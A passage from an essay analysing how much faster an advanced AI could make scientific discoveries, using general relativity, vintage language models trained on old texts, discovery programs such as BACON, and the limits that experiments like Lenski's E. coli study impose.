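Some commenters defended Yudkowsky's claim by appealing to Solomonoff induction. They argued that general relativity might take less than a kilobyte to write as a program, while a few images contain megabytes of data. A mind used to the geometry of curved spaces might also find Einstein's equations about as simple as Newton's. Newton's law looks much shorter to us partly because we take flat space for granted and do not count the symbols needed to describe it.

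titotal replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols and is much easier to simulate. Ease of simulation is irrelevant here, because Solomonoff induction counts the length of a program and ignores how long it takes to run. But titotal also allowed that general relativity could be the simpler theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism. The AI with three frames of an apple does not know any of that.

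Comparing kilobytes with megabytes is misleading anyway, because data can help to choose between theories only where their predictions differ. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same value for every pixel in a video of a falling apple. If the shortest program for Einstein's theory is 100 bits longer than the shortest for Newton's, the odds against Einstein's theory start at about 10³⁰ to 1 and will be the same after a million hours of such video. If the programs are equally long, the odds start at 1 to 1 and the video doesn't change them.

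A program that outputs the video must also contain more than the laws of physics. It must specify that there is a camera, where it points, how it turns light into numbers, and what an apple looks like. One commenter argued that these linking rules would be much longer than the laws. Solomonoff induction would then favour programs with stranger laws and simpler linking rules, such as one that draws a red ball moving faster and faster down a screen. Another commenter guessed that the linking rules would fit into about a megabyte, and that a gigabyte of video of an apple falling in a forest might be enough to identify the laws. Nobody in the discussion had calculated any of these lengths.

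Other commenters pointed out that somebody must have built the camera. A purely Newtonian world would probably have no chemistry, and so no apples or engineers. A reasoner that could work out which laws allow engineers to exist might favour quantum mechanics and relativity before making any measurements. This might be possible in principle, but nobody knows how to do the calculation.

### Mercury before the eclipse

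The physicists of 1915 had much better evidence than three frames of an apple. On If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that general relativity was "clearly correct" even before the eclipse because it explained Mercury's orbit. Scientists discounted this success because astronomers had measured the orbit before Einstein proposed the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think that counting only new observations as evidence is a crutch for people prone to hindsight, bias and cheating.

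Philosophers call a related puzzle the problem of old evidence. A physicist who is already certain that Mercury's orbit has an anomalous precession of 43 arcseconds per century cannot become more confident in a theory by learning that figure again. A common answer is that physicists learned something new in November 1915, which was that Einstein's theory gives this figure.

As a rough calculation, suppose a wrong theory was equally likely to predict any figure from 0 to 100 arcseconds. It would have had a 2 per cent chance of coming within one arcsecond of 43. A physicist who had given general relativity a 10 per cent chance of being right should then have raised that to about 85 per cent because of the match.

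The failed calculation of 1913 shows that Einstein did not design his theory to fit Mercury, since he was willing to keep a version that gave 18 arcseconds per century. But he later published the success without mentioning the failure, so readers could not know how many theories he had tried. Besso had also tested a rival theory by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström against Mercury's motion, and it failed too. With three attempts, the chance that at least one would match by luck is about 6 per cent, so the physicist's confidence should rise only to about 65 per cent. The rule against old evidence protects people from this kind of selective reporting, but ignoring Mercury would have left the physicist at 10 per cent.

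Some of the other evidence was against Einstein. His theory predicts that light from the Sun should be slightly redder than light from the same atoms on Earth. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (Will, 2014) reports that an astronomer at Mount Wilson found no such shift in 1917, and that an Indian observatory got an inconclusive result in 1918. Reliable measurements came only decades later, because moving gas in the Sun also shifts the light. Two American astronomers also found no bending of starlight in photographs of eclipses in 1900 and 1918. A careful thinker in early 1919 could reasonably have believed general relativity, but calling it "clearly correct" would have been too strong.

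Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people gave Mercury's orbit too little weight. According to Will, it seems to have played a smaller part in the early debates than the bending of light, even though Einstein had published both results on the same day (*The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, 2020). Some sceptical astronomers kept looking for the planet Vulcan.

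The eclipse results were also better evidence than *Einstein's Speed* implies by attributing them to luck. General relativity predicts that light passing the edge of the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the value Newton's theory gives if gravity pulls on light as it does on matter. The British team on the island of Principe measured 1.60 ± 0.31 arcseconds, and the team at Sobral in Brazil measured 1.98 ± 0.12. The Principe result differs from the Newtonian value by 2.3 times its stated error, and the Sobral result differs by nine times its own. Daniel Kennefick argues in *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007) that the observations justified ruling out the Newtonian value. When astronomers remeasured the main Sobral plates in 1979, they got nearly the same deflection with smaller errors.

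An eclipse test before 1915 might have helped Einstein find general relativity. German and American teams travelled to the Crimea to measure the bending of starlight by the sun during the eclipse of August 1914, but war and bad weather stopped them. Good measurements would have shown about twice the bending Einstein then predicted, more than a year before he corrected his equations.

### Evolution and undiscovered knowledge

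Phil Goetz, who had estimated how slowly important knowledge grows, argued in 2009 that existing data must contain a vast number of discoveries that nobody has made. He compared science with evolution. About 64 per cent of protein domains, the modules that make up proteins, had evolved by about two billion years ago, but animals became intelligent much later. Each additional bit of genetic information therefore seemed to produce more intelligence than the one before, whereas each additional paper was producing a smaller amount of important knowledge.

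Goetz assumed that genetic information i grows as the logarithm of time t and that intelligence grows as eᵗ. Intelligence therefore grows as e to the power eⁱ. Important scientific knowledge grows at most in proportion to information, and perhaps only as its logarithm. If scientists could in principle turn information into ideas as productively as evolution turned it into intelligence, people have made only a vanishingly small fraction of the discoveries their data allows.

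Goetz called these assumptions irresponsible and had not fitted the formulas to data. The formulas' results also depend on the unit of time. Life has existed for roughly 3.8 billion years, so eᵗ is about 45 if t is in billions of years, but has more than a billion digits if t is in years.

The comparison between evolution and science also fails because intelligence evolved through a steady supply of new data, not a fixed set. Each organism's survival or death was a new experiment, and animals with large brains also learned from experiences that were not recorded in their genes. The growth of intelligence may therefore show the value of new data as much as the value of using old data better.

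Goetz's conclusion also conflicts with the limit on how much information a bit can hold. If both answers to each question were equally likely beforehand, i bits of data can settle at most i independent yes-or-no questions about the world, so they cannot support e to the power eⁱ independent discoveries about it. They could still lead to any number of theorems, or to many unnoticed consequences of known laws. Existing data may well contain a great many undiscovered results, but we can't estimate how many from the comparison with evolution.

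### Ten thousand people with the records of 1900

In an online debate about nanotechnology, one participant proposed a thought experiment in which ten thousand of the smartest scientists and engineers receive every book that existed in 1900 and a huge amount of video of the world at that time. They have perfect memories and can think for a billion years. They can also do 10³⁰ arithmetic operations on a computer, which would take one of today's largest supercomputers about 30,000 years. But they cannot run any useful experiments. The participant thought there was a good chance that they could reinvent nearly everything in the modern world and get it to work on the first attempt, often by building it much stronger than necessary.

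The other participant in the debate, who ran a nanotechnology company, disagreed. A billion years of thought will not reveal how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. Published results are often wrong, and without experiments the team could not tell which ones to trust. The proposal also benefits from hindsight, because it concerns inventions we already know are possible.

Both are partly right, because the records of 1900 bear on some later discoveries much more than on others. The team would probably find special relativity. They might also find general relativity, which they could check against Newcomb's figure for Mercury. They might even have some evidence for the atomic nucleus. By the end of 1900, Max Planck had estimated the constant now named after him and the charge of the electron, and other physicists had measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass.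 In Niels Bohr's 1913 model, where electrons circle a nucleus, these three numbers determine the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines. The 1900 values give those wavelengths to within about 15 per cent, so a team that thought of the model could test it without firing alpha particles at gold foil.

Superconductivity would have been much harder to infer. Nobody had cooled a metal to four degrees above absolute zero by 1900, so the team would have had to predict the effect from quantum mechanics. Even after physicists discovered it in 1911, they took until 1957 to explain it. And if nothing in the records is correlated with a fact, no amount of thought can recover it. Nobody can run this experiment, but researchers can try a much weaker version with language models trained only on old texts.

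### Listing, ranking and relying on a hypothesis

Much of the disagreement about the apple comes from confusing three achievements: listing a hypothesis, ranking it above its rivals, and having enough evidence to rely on it.

Listing a hypothesis takes thought but doesn't require data. Solomonoff induction includes every computable theory before seeing any data. Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence would consider general relativity after three frames of video is quite plausible if its list of hypotheses is long enough. But a theory that is one of a trillion candidates doesn't help much with prediction.

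To rank a hypothesis first, a reasoner needs evidence against its rivals or a good reason to think it simpler. In 1913, Einstein's draft theory of gravity competed with Nordström's, which was simpler. Weinstein explains that the two made almost the same predictions, neither explained Mercury's orbit, and nobody could decide between them on the evidence. If someone had thought of the final version of general relativity that year, they could have ranked it above both using evidence that already existed, because it explained Mercury's orbit. With the three frames, by contrast, a reasoner might think of the theory but could not rank it first.

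A hypothesis can also rank first and still probably be wrong. If it has a probability of 5 per cent and each of its many rivals has less than 1 per cent, it is the best guess but too unlikely to rely on. In *Einstein’s Arrogance*, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein had good reason to be confident before the eclipse, because he must already have had a great deal of evidence to single out the right theory from so many. But Einstein was also confident when he was wrong. In the spring of 1915, after the mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita objected to the draft theory, Einstein replied that he was now even more convinced of it, but he gave it up that autumn.

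The amount of evidence engineers need before relying on a theory depends on how bad a mistake would be, and sometimes they can avoid relying on the theory at all. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of GPS. A test satellite launched in 1977 carried a correction for relativity that engineers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about three weeks and found that the satellite's clock gained about 38 microseconds a day, very nearly what Einstein's theory predicted. Then they switched the correction on.

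## Language models trained only on texts from before a discovery

At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a way to run the thought experiment with an actual AI system. He suggested training the system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it would find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis meant this as a test for artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A success would also show that the information available in 1911 was enough to find the theory.

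A *vintage language model* is trained only on texts written before a chosen date, which determines how much of a discovery is left for the model to make. By the end of 1911, special relativity, Minkowski's space-time, tensor calculus and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent were all in print. To reach general relativity, a model trained on these texts would still have to connect gravity with curved space-time and find the right equations, which took Einstein four more years. A model with a 1906 cut-off would also have to come up with the equivalence of gravity and acceleration.

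If an ordinary modern model is asked to pretend that the year is 1911, it is hard to tell whether its answers come from reasoning or memory, because it has read about general relativity many times. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of a model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model had to say which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of existing results, in three cases from history and two invented ones. It chose correctly in 87 per cent of 60 trials with the original names, but in only 48 per cent, about what guessing would give, when the names were disguised. The paper concludes that the model behaved as though it was recalling rather than judging.

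In one exception to that pattern, the model chose correctly between relativity and Lorentz's ether theory in all twelve trials, even when the theories were disguised. It may have judged this case well or recognised relativity without the names. A vintage model would avoid this uncertainty, provided its training texts contained nothing later than the cut-off.

### Michael Hla's model of 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a vintage model called Machina Mirabilis to see whether it could come up with quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. It has 3.3 billion parameters, and Hla trained it on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, with extra training in physics. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?"; Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) describes the results, drawing on a report in *Nature*. Hla gave the model descriptions of phenomena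 that people could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, in which someone in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration.

The model's best-known answer, about the photoelectric effect, described light as breaking up into many separate pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta that Einstein published in 1905, but the model did not develop it. Most of the model's answers failed. They sounded like physics of the period but did not connect the phenomena to each other.

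Even the model's near miss may come more from what it had read than from reasoning. In 1897, the physicist George Stokes proposed that X-rays consist of many independent pulses in the ether, and nineteenth-century books also discussed Newton's older theory that light is a stream of particles. Einstein proposed, more specifically, that each quantum carries an energy proportional to the light's frequency, which predicts how fast the electrons should leave the metal. A grader who knows this prediction can easily read it into a vague sentence about pulses.

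The prompts also included some of the work that led to the discoveries. In 1900, physicists knew that light can knock electrons out of metal, but Philipp Lenard found only in 1902 that brighter light does not give each electron more energy. A prompt that mentions his result gives the model evidence from after its cut-off. The prompt with Einstein's lift thought experiment gives away even more, because it contains the principle from which he started. A model that answered that gravity and acceleration are equivalent would have drawn the conclusion from Einstein's example without having to think of the example itself.

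The model's failure is even less informative than its near miss, because the model was weak at much easier problems. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave several vintage models a standard set of difficult school science questions, most of which have four possible answers. Hla's model got 23.9 per cent right, about what guessing would give. Qwen3-4B, a modern model of similar size, got 51.6 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, since some school science was unknown in 1900. Still, if a model has to guess at school science, its failure doesn't show whether a good physicist could have found quantum theory.

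Hla also trained a model on texts from before 1905. According to its model card, *GPT-1905*, the model is the same size but was trained on about 40 billion tokens, including Max Planck's early quantum work and Lorentz's theory of the electron. The texts are English-language books and newspapers, but Planck, Einstein and Minkowski published their most important papers in German, so even a brilliant reader of these texts would have known less about current physics than a student in Berlin.

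### Programs and students with the right data

Long before language models existed, researchers tested whether computers could repeat past discoveries, usually by giving the computer the relevant data. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed BACON, a program that used a few simple rules to look for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, BACON calculated their ratio. If one rose as the other fell, it calculated their product. If a result was the same in every row, it reported a law.

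These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit, P. The table shows the steps, with distances in units of the Earth's distance and times in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
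| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Yulin Qin and Simon then gave fourteen students the same kind of data without telling them that it came from planets or what the columns meant. Four found Kepler's law, and a fifth came close.

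Kepler published a book about the spacing of the planets in 1596 and found the third law in 1618. If a student needed an hour or two to find it, the speedup factor over those 22 years was around 100,000. That factor doesn't measure how much better at astronomy the four in fourteen successful students were than Kepler, because they started with the two right columns of data and knew that they were looking for a law. Kepler had to decide that distance and period were the quantities to compare, after trying to explain the planets' spacing with nested geometric solids and their motions with musical harmonies. He also needed good distances, which he got by working for years with Tycho Brahe's observations.

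Later programs could find more complicated formulas but had similar help. BBC Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2?* describes a 2009 program at Cornell University that found laws of motion in data from a swinging pendulum, and a 2018 program at MIT that worked out the laws of simulated worlds by observing a bouncing ball. Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything?* describes how the physicist Max Tegmark and his student Silviu-Marian Udrescu used a program to recover 100 equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures from data. They had generated the data from the equations, so they knew each data set contained a formula and which quantities it involved.

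BBC Science Focus suggests that an AI could find E = mc² in the same way, if someone built a simulated world where objects seem to get heavier as they speed up. A programmer would need to know special relativity to build that world. The AI would then have a much easier problem than Einstein, who had no measurements of objects gaining mass and had to work out that they should.

### talkie and its modern twin

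A vintage model trained on a large library has to find the relevant facts itself. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that was the largest of this kind they knew of in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose that cut-off because American works up to the end of 1930 are out of copyright. It is too late for Hassabis's test, but they suggest testing whether such a model could arrive at later ideas, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers or the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935.

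So far they have measured how improbable later events are according to the model. They calculated the probability that talkie assigns to each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*, and expressed it as a score in bits per byte of text. A 100-byte description that scores 1 bit per byte has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. At 1.2 bits per byte, the probability is 1 in 2¹²⁰, about a million times smaller. The average score rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

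This suggests that the cut-off mostly worked, but the model's surprise at later events is a poor measure of its foresight. Part of the surprise comes from names such as Sputnik, which nobody in 1930 could have guessed. Low surprise is also ambiguous, because the model may have predicted the event or been trained on text about it. To test scientific foresight, researchers could compare the model's surprise at a true later theory with its surprise at a false one written in the same style and with equally familiar words.

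Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin, a model with the same design and amount of computation, on text from the web. Comparing the two models helps separate the effect of the old texts from the effect of the model's size. The twin did better on standard tests overall, though the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

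Poor transcription probably explains some of the rest. Scanning software makes many mistakes with old print. In controlled experiments, a model trained on its output learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on copies typed by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70 per cent. Physics texts are likely to be affected more than most, because scanners garble equations.

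In another experiment, vintage models of different sizes were shown a few short programs in Python, a language invented around 1990, and then had to write new ones. A problem counted as solved if any of a model's 100 attempts worked. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, but improved slowly with size. All the correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. Given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, a real but very small step beyond the texts it was trained on.

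### Leakage

*Leakage* is information from after a model's cutoff date that gets into its training data. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Zhang reports that it can also answer some questions about the 1950s.

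Later knowledge can get into the training data through a wrongly dated book or a modern introduction to an old one. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that sometimes produces the words "Digitized by Google". Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems used to improve the scans also sometimes insert modern facts.

Even a tiny amount of leakage could invalidate Hassabis's test. If one token in 100,000 of talkie's training data came from later texts, that would be 2.6 million tokens, or about twenty books. A single popular account of general relativity among them might be enough. Asking the model about later presidents and wars would not necessarily reveal the leakage, since a book on relativity might not mention them.

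Training a model to hold conversations can also introduce modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used one version of Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers and another to converse with it. An earlier version of talkie wrote in bulleted lists after this training. This kind of influence could be a serious flaw in a physics test, because a modern judge might reward answers that sound like relativity.

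Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this leakage with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cut-off of 1913. When they trained it for conversation, they limited its answers to words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the". They also removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions from the training texts, although they don't think anyone can eliminate leakage completely.

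That cut-off is close to the one Hassabis proposed, but TypewriterLM is a poor candidate for finding general relativity. It got 27.9 per cent of the difficult school science questions right, compared with 35.6 per cent for talkie. Its dedicated collection of scientific papers, from the Royal Society in London, supplied only 0.13 per cent of its training text. The Harvard library books that supplied most of the rest contain more science, but all the training text is in English.

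Larger vintage models may follow. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training one comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. In September, *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-parameter talkie. Although talkie was trained only on texts from the past, its conversational version scored 22.6 on the test's questions about the past, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, a modern model.

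Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be much more capable than talkie but far weaker than the AI systems that were proving new theorems in 2026. Developers might improve a vintage model further by using mathematics exercises from before its cut-off to train it to reason, which would make it more capable without teaching it later physics.

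### Interpreting a success or a failure

Suppose a vintage model with no knowledge from after 1900 wrote down the equations of general relativity and used them to calculate the drift in Mercury's orbit. This would show that the evidence available in 1900 was enough to find the theory, even if historians thought Einstein had needed later evidence. The lag for general relativity would then be at least fifteen years. If the model took a month, the speedup factor for finding the theory would be at least 180. Both figures could be higher, because a better reasoner might have succeeded with the evidence available in 1880 or finished in a day.

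The result would be much weaker if people had helped the model choose among its answers, for example if a physicist had read ten thousand of them and published the one that resembled Einstein's. The model could rank its own theories of gravity by checking them against Newcomb's figure for Mercury, but the texts of 1900 offered fewer ways to check a theory of light quanta. If the model succeeded only after reading about Einstein's lift thought experiment, the lower bound would apply to a reasoner who already had his most important idea.

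A failure by one of today's vintage models sets no upper bound on what advanced AI could have done with the same evidence. Even people of the time did better, since Planck and Einstein found the theories that Hla's model could not. Researchers could learn more from a failure by also testing the modern twin. They could give it Einstein's equations and ask it to calculate Mercury's orbit. If it couldn't, the model would be too weak for the test, and researchers could conclude nothing about the evidence from the vintage model's failure to find the equations.

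A failure would mean more if the vintage model was good at advanced mathematics, had been trained on physics journals in German and French, and had made thousands of attempts. Forecasters would then have some reason to think that the old evidence was not enough for reasoners of that kind to find the theory. Testing a series of increasingly large models would also help. If larger models got steadily closer to the theory, a still larger one might find it. Even if they got no closer, a reasoner that works differently might still succeed.

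### Zahavy's missing step

Zahavy thinks making language models larger will not be enough. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction (working out what follows from given assumptions), induction (finding general patterns in many examples), and abduction (inventing a new explanation for something puzzling). He considers language models good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that produced the equivalence principle.

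One of Zahavy's reasons is that before general relativity, Newton's theory fitted almost all the data, so a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had very little to correct. It would probably have kept the theory and added the planet Vulcan to explain the remaining error. His other reason is that Einstein imagined what a falling person would feel, whereas a language model has only words. Zahavy therefore recommends training AI in simulated physical worlds where it can act and observe the consequences.

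The first reason applies to human physicists too, because Newton's theory fitted the data just as well for them. It shows that reducing prediction error is not enough to find general relativity. But a trained model can also follow other instructions, such as looking for contradictions between accepted theories. Zahavy himself thinks an AI could plausibly notice, if not resolve, the conflict between Maxwell's theory of light and Newton's absolute time.

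As for the second reason, everyone before Einstein knew what falling feels like, and that experience did not lead them to the equivalence principle. Physical experience may have helped Einstein, but nobody has shown that it was necessary. Anyone can describe his lift thought experiment in a few sentences, and nineteenth-century physics books are full of thought experiments described in words.

AI's work in mathematics in 2026 is some evidence that AI is not generally unable to make such jumps. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and Zhang reports that the MIT researcher Sendhil Mullainathan considers the disproof a genuine conceptual advance. However, Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences.

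Zahavy also cites an experiment by Mullainathan and colleagues that fits his view better. Zhang dates it to July 2026, but Vafa, Chang and colleagues published it a year earlier in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated planets orbiting many different suns under Newton's laws and trained a model to predict each planet's next position. The model made good predictions even for solar systems it had not seen.

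To find out whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravity, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little more, on the strength and direction of the force at points along an orbit. A system that already represented gravity correctly should have needed only a few examples, but the model predicted the forces badly. When the researchers looked for a formula to describe its predictions, they found a different wrong law for each set of solar systems. The model had apparently learned shortcuts that worked only for orbits.

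Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure largely to the model's design. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals about two million kilometres wide and treated them like separate words. It began training without any information about which intervals were close together in space. It learned this only roughly, so it could not measure distances well, and the force of gravity depends on distance.

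Liu and colleagues gave the model ordinary continuous coordinates and added small random errors to the training data so that it would learn to handle errors in its own predictions. With these two changes, the model learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, rather than the orbit's long history, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

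The third change works because of the form of Newton's laws. If r₀ is the planet's position now, r₋₁ its position one short time step Δt ago, and r₁ its next position, then

r₁ ≈ 2r₀ − r₋₁ − GM r₀ (Δt)² / |r₀|³,

where M is the Sun's mass and G is the constant that sets the strength of gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the Sun. A model that can see a long stretch of the orbit can make good predictions by continuing the ellipse. With only the last few positions, it has too little of the curve to do this reliably and does better by calculating the pull.

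The reply therefore shows that Vafa and colleagues had not found a limit on all models of this type. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they wanted the model to find, and their third change gave it part of the answer. Hiding the earlier positions built in the assumption that a planet's next move depends only on where it is now and how it is moving, which Newton had to discover for himself.

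## How far the need for experiments limits the speedup

A vintage language model can use only the evidence in its training texts. Scientists can gather more, but they often have to wait for it, for example while cells divide, and greater intelligence would not shorten that wait.

The need for experiments is central to Kevin Kelly's argument in *Thinkism*, published in The Technium in September 2008. Kelly mocks the belief that anyone can solve a problem by thinking hard enough about it. He targets a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI works out within hours how artificial proteins fold, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later receives by courier the parts of a device that can build advanced nanotechnology. He imagines such an AI appearing on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and says "not much" will happen the next day.

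Kelly's reason is that the existing literature does not contain enough data, so nobody could find out how cells age just by reading every published paper. Researchers need experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers have to check the simulation against real cells, which still grow and age at their normal rate.

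This is a good argument against instant discovery, but it doesn't set an upper bound on the speedup. Kelly hopes that AI will accelerate discovery significantly, but he also suggests that thinking may be only a small part of science. If thinking takes a fifth of the time, faster thinking alone would speed science up by at most a quarter, so Kelly must expect either that thinking takes a larger share or that experiments will get shorter.

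Protein folding has since provided evidence for both sides. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, and each prediction took minutes or hours instead of months. But AlphaFold was trained on some 170,000 structures that researchers had determined by experiment over about fifty years.

### Eighty-two thousand generations

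Richard Lenski's experiment on bacteria seems to be an ideal example for Kelly's argument, because nearly all the time is spent waiting for the bacteria to breed. In February 1988 Lenski put the gut bacterium *E. coli* into twelve flasks of liquid containing a little glucose. Almost every day since, someone has moved 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes 6.6 doublings, and stop when the glucose runs out.

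Lenski started his experiment to find out whether evolution slows down in an unchanging environment and whether separate populations evolve in the same way (Fox and Lenski, *From Here to Eternity*, 2015). He planned to run it for 2,000 generations, which took less than a year. By September 2025, it had reached 82,000 (Barrick, *Return of the coli*, 2025).

At 6.6 generations a day, 82,000 generations take 34 years. Lenski's experiment took about 37.5 years because the laboratory sometimes paused it, such as during the pandemic, or went back to earlier samples after contamination. A scientist who thought infinitely fast but followed the same procedure would therefore have been only 1.1 times faster.

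Changing the procedure could shorten the experiment more. In this liquid the bacteria double roughly once an hour, so they probably run out of glucose after about eight hours and stop growing until somebody moves them to fresh liquid the next day. If they grew without a break, 82,000 generations would take a little over nine years. In a rich broth, where *E. coli* can double every twenty minutes, they would take about three. Either change would make it a different experiment, since Lenski's bacteria also adapted to the daily cycle. The original strain took about an hour to start growing in fresh liquid, but its descendants start at once.

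Equipment also limited the experiment. A colleague had urged Lenski to use 30 to 50 populations, but his shaking machine held only twelve flasks, according to *The Forever Experiment*. Many laboratories now use robots and plastic plates with 96 small wells, each holding its own population. Running more populations does not make them reach generation 82,000 any sooner, but it raises the chance of seeing a rare mutation early.

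The experiment's best-known result was a rare event of this kind. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, one flask became unusually cloudy because some of its bacteria had begun to feed on citrate, as Mauger describes in *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025). *E. coli* normally cannot do this when oxygen is present. The liquid had always contained about twelve times as much citrate as glucose. The citrate was left over from a 1950 recipe for a different kind of experiment, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*.

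In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, the biologists Minnich and Hovde (2025) argue that the fifteen-year wait for this mutation was unnecessary. In work published in 1982, Barry Hall had obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* in 14 days. Minnich and Hovde's group repeated this with citrate as the only food and got citrate-eating bacteria within 12 to 100 generations. When they followed Lenski's procedure but left the bacteria in each flask for a week instead of a day, it took one or two weeks.

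Comparing 15 years with 14 days overstates the speedup, which would be a factor of about 390 without making the bacteria breed any faster, because Hall's and Minnich's groups used a different strain of *E. coli*. Lenski's strain has a broken gene and needed an additional, very rare mutation to make full use of citrate. Lenski and others also consider the quick experiments irrelevant to how the ability arose in the flask, since he wanted to see what evolution would do if he left it alone and had not set out to breed citrate-eaters.

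How long a scientist must wait therefore depends on the question. By choosing the right conditions, a scientist can find out in weeks whether *E. coli* can evolve to eat citrate, and through which mutations, but must wait for all 82,000 generations to see what happens over that span.

Lenski's student Zachary Blount wanted to know whether the citrate mutation could have happened at any time or only after earlier mutations had made it possible. Lenski's group had frozen samples every 500 generations, so Blount revived bacteria from different dates and started thousands of new populations from them. The ability to use citrate reappeared mostly in descendants of the later samples, which suggested that earlier mutations had helped. Blount avoided another fifteen-year wait by running the populations side by side, but he needed frozen samples from the first fifteen years to do it.

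### Ways to wait less

Yudkowsky and Soares answer arguments like Kelly's on If Anyone Builds It. They expect minds much faster than ours to notice that experiments are slowing them down, and then to work on the experiments. *Think Twice* (2013), an earlier reply to Kelly, also recommends choosing experiments better and running them faster, more efficiently and in parallel.

A fast thinker can begin with existing data. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* described how thousands of AI agents took 32 minutes to analyse existing measurements from millions of mouse brain cells. The agents compared the effects of disrupting various genes with the scientific literature and identified possible biological mechanisms. That month, two amateur astronomers used OpenAI's Astra to search public data from NASA's Kepler and TESS space telescopes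 for planets around other stars, according to OpenAI's *Searching for distant planets with Astra*.

Both projects saved the time that new measurements would have taken, but neither ended with an established fact. Biologists still have to test the mechanisms, and professional astronomers still have to look more closely at the stars.

Many tests can also run at once. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds per cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a fast thinker could combine many tests in one experiment and untangle the results afterwards. Biologists already do something similar when they disrupt different genes in different cells of one sample and then measure all the cells together. The data is harder to interpret than data from separate experiments, but an AI could interpret it quickly.

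Yudkowsky and Soares's ideas for new instruments are more speculative. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, an AI might order one bacterium with the genes to make them all, or one that follows instructions sent by radio, so that the AI would not have to wait for people to carry them out. Such a bacterium might save a great deal of time, but the AI would first have to develop it, probably through many experiments at ordinary speed.

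The last method is to prepare for several outcomes before knowing which will occur. Engineers cannot easily repair a space probe, so they give it general-purpose instruments that scientists can use in new ways from Earth. In 2020, governments paid companies to manufacture COVID vaccines before the trials had shown which ones worked. This did not shorten the trials, but doses were ready when they ended. Preparing this way saves time but can be expensive, because some of the preparations turn out to be useless.

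### The Human Genome Project

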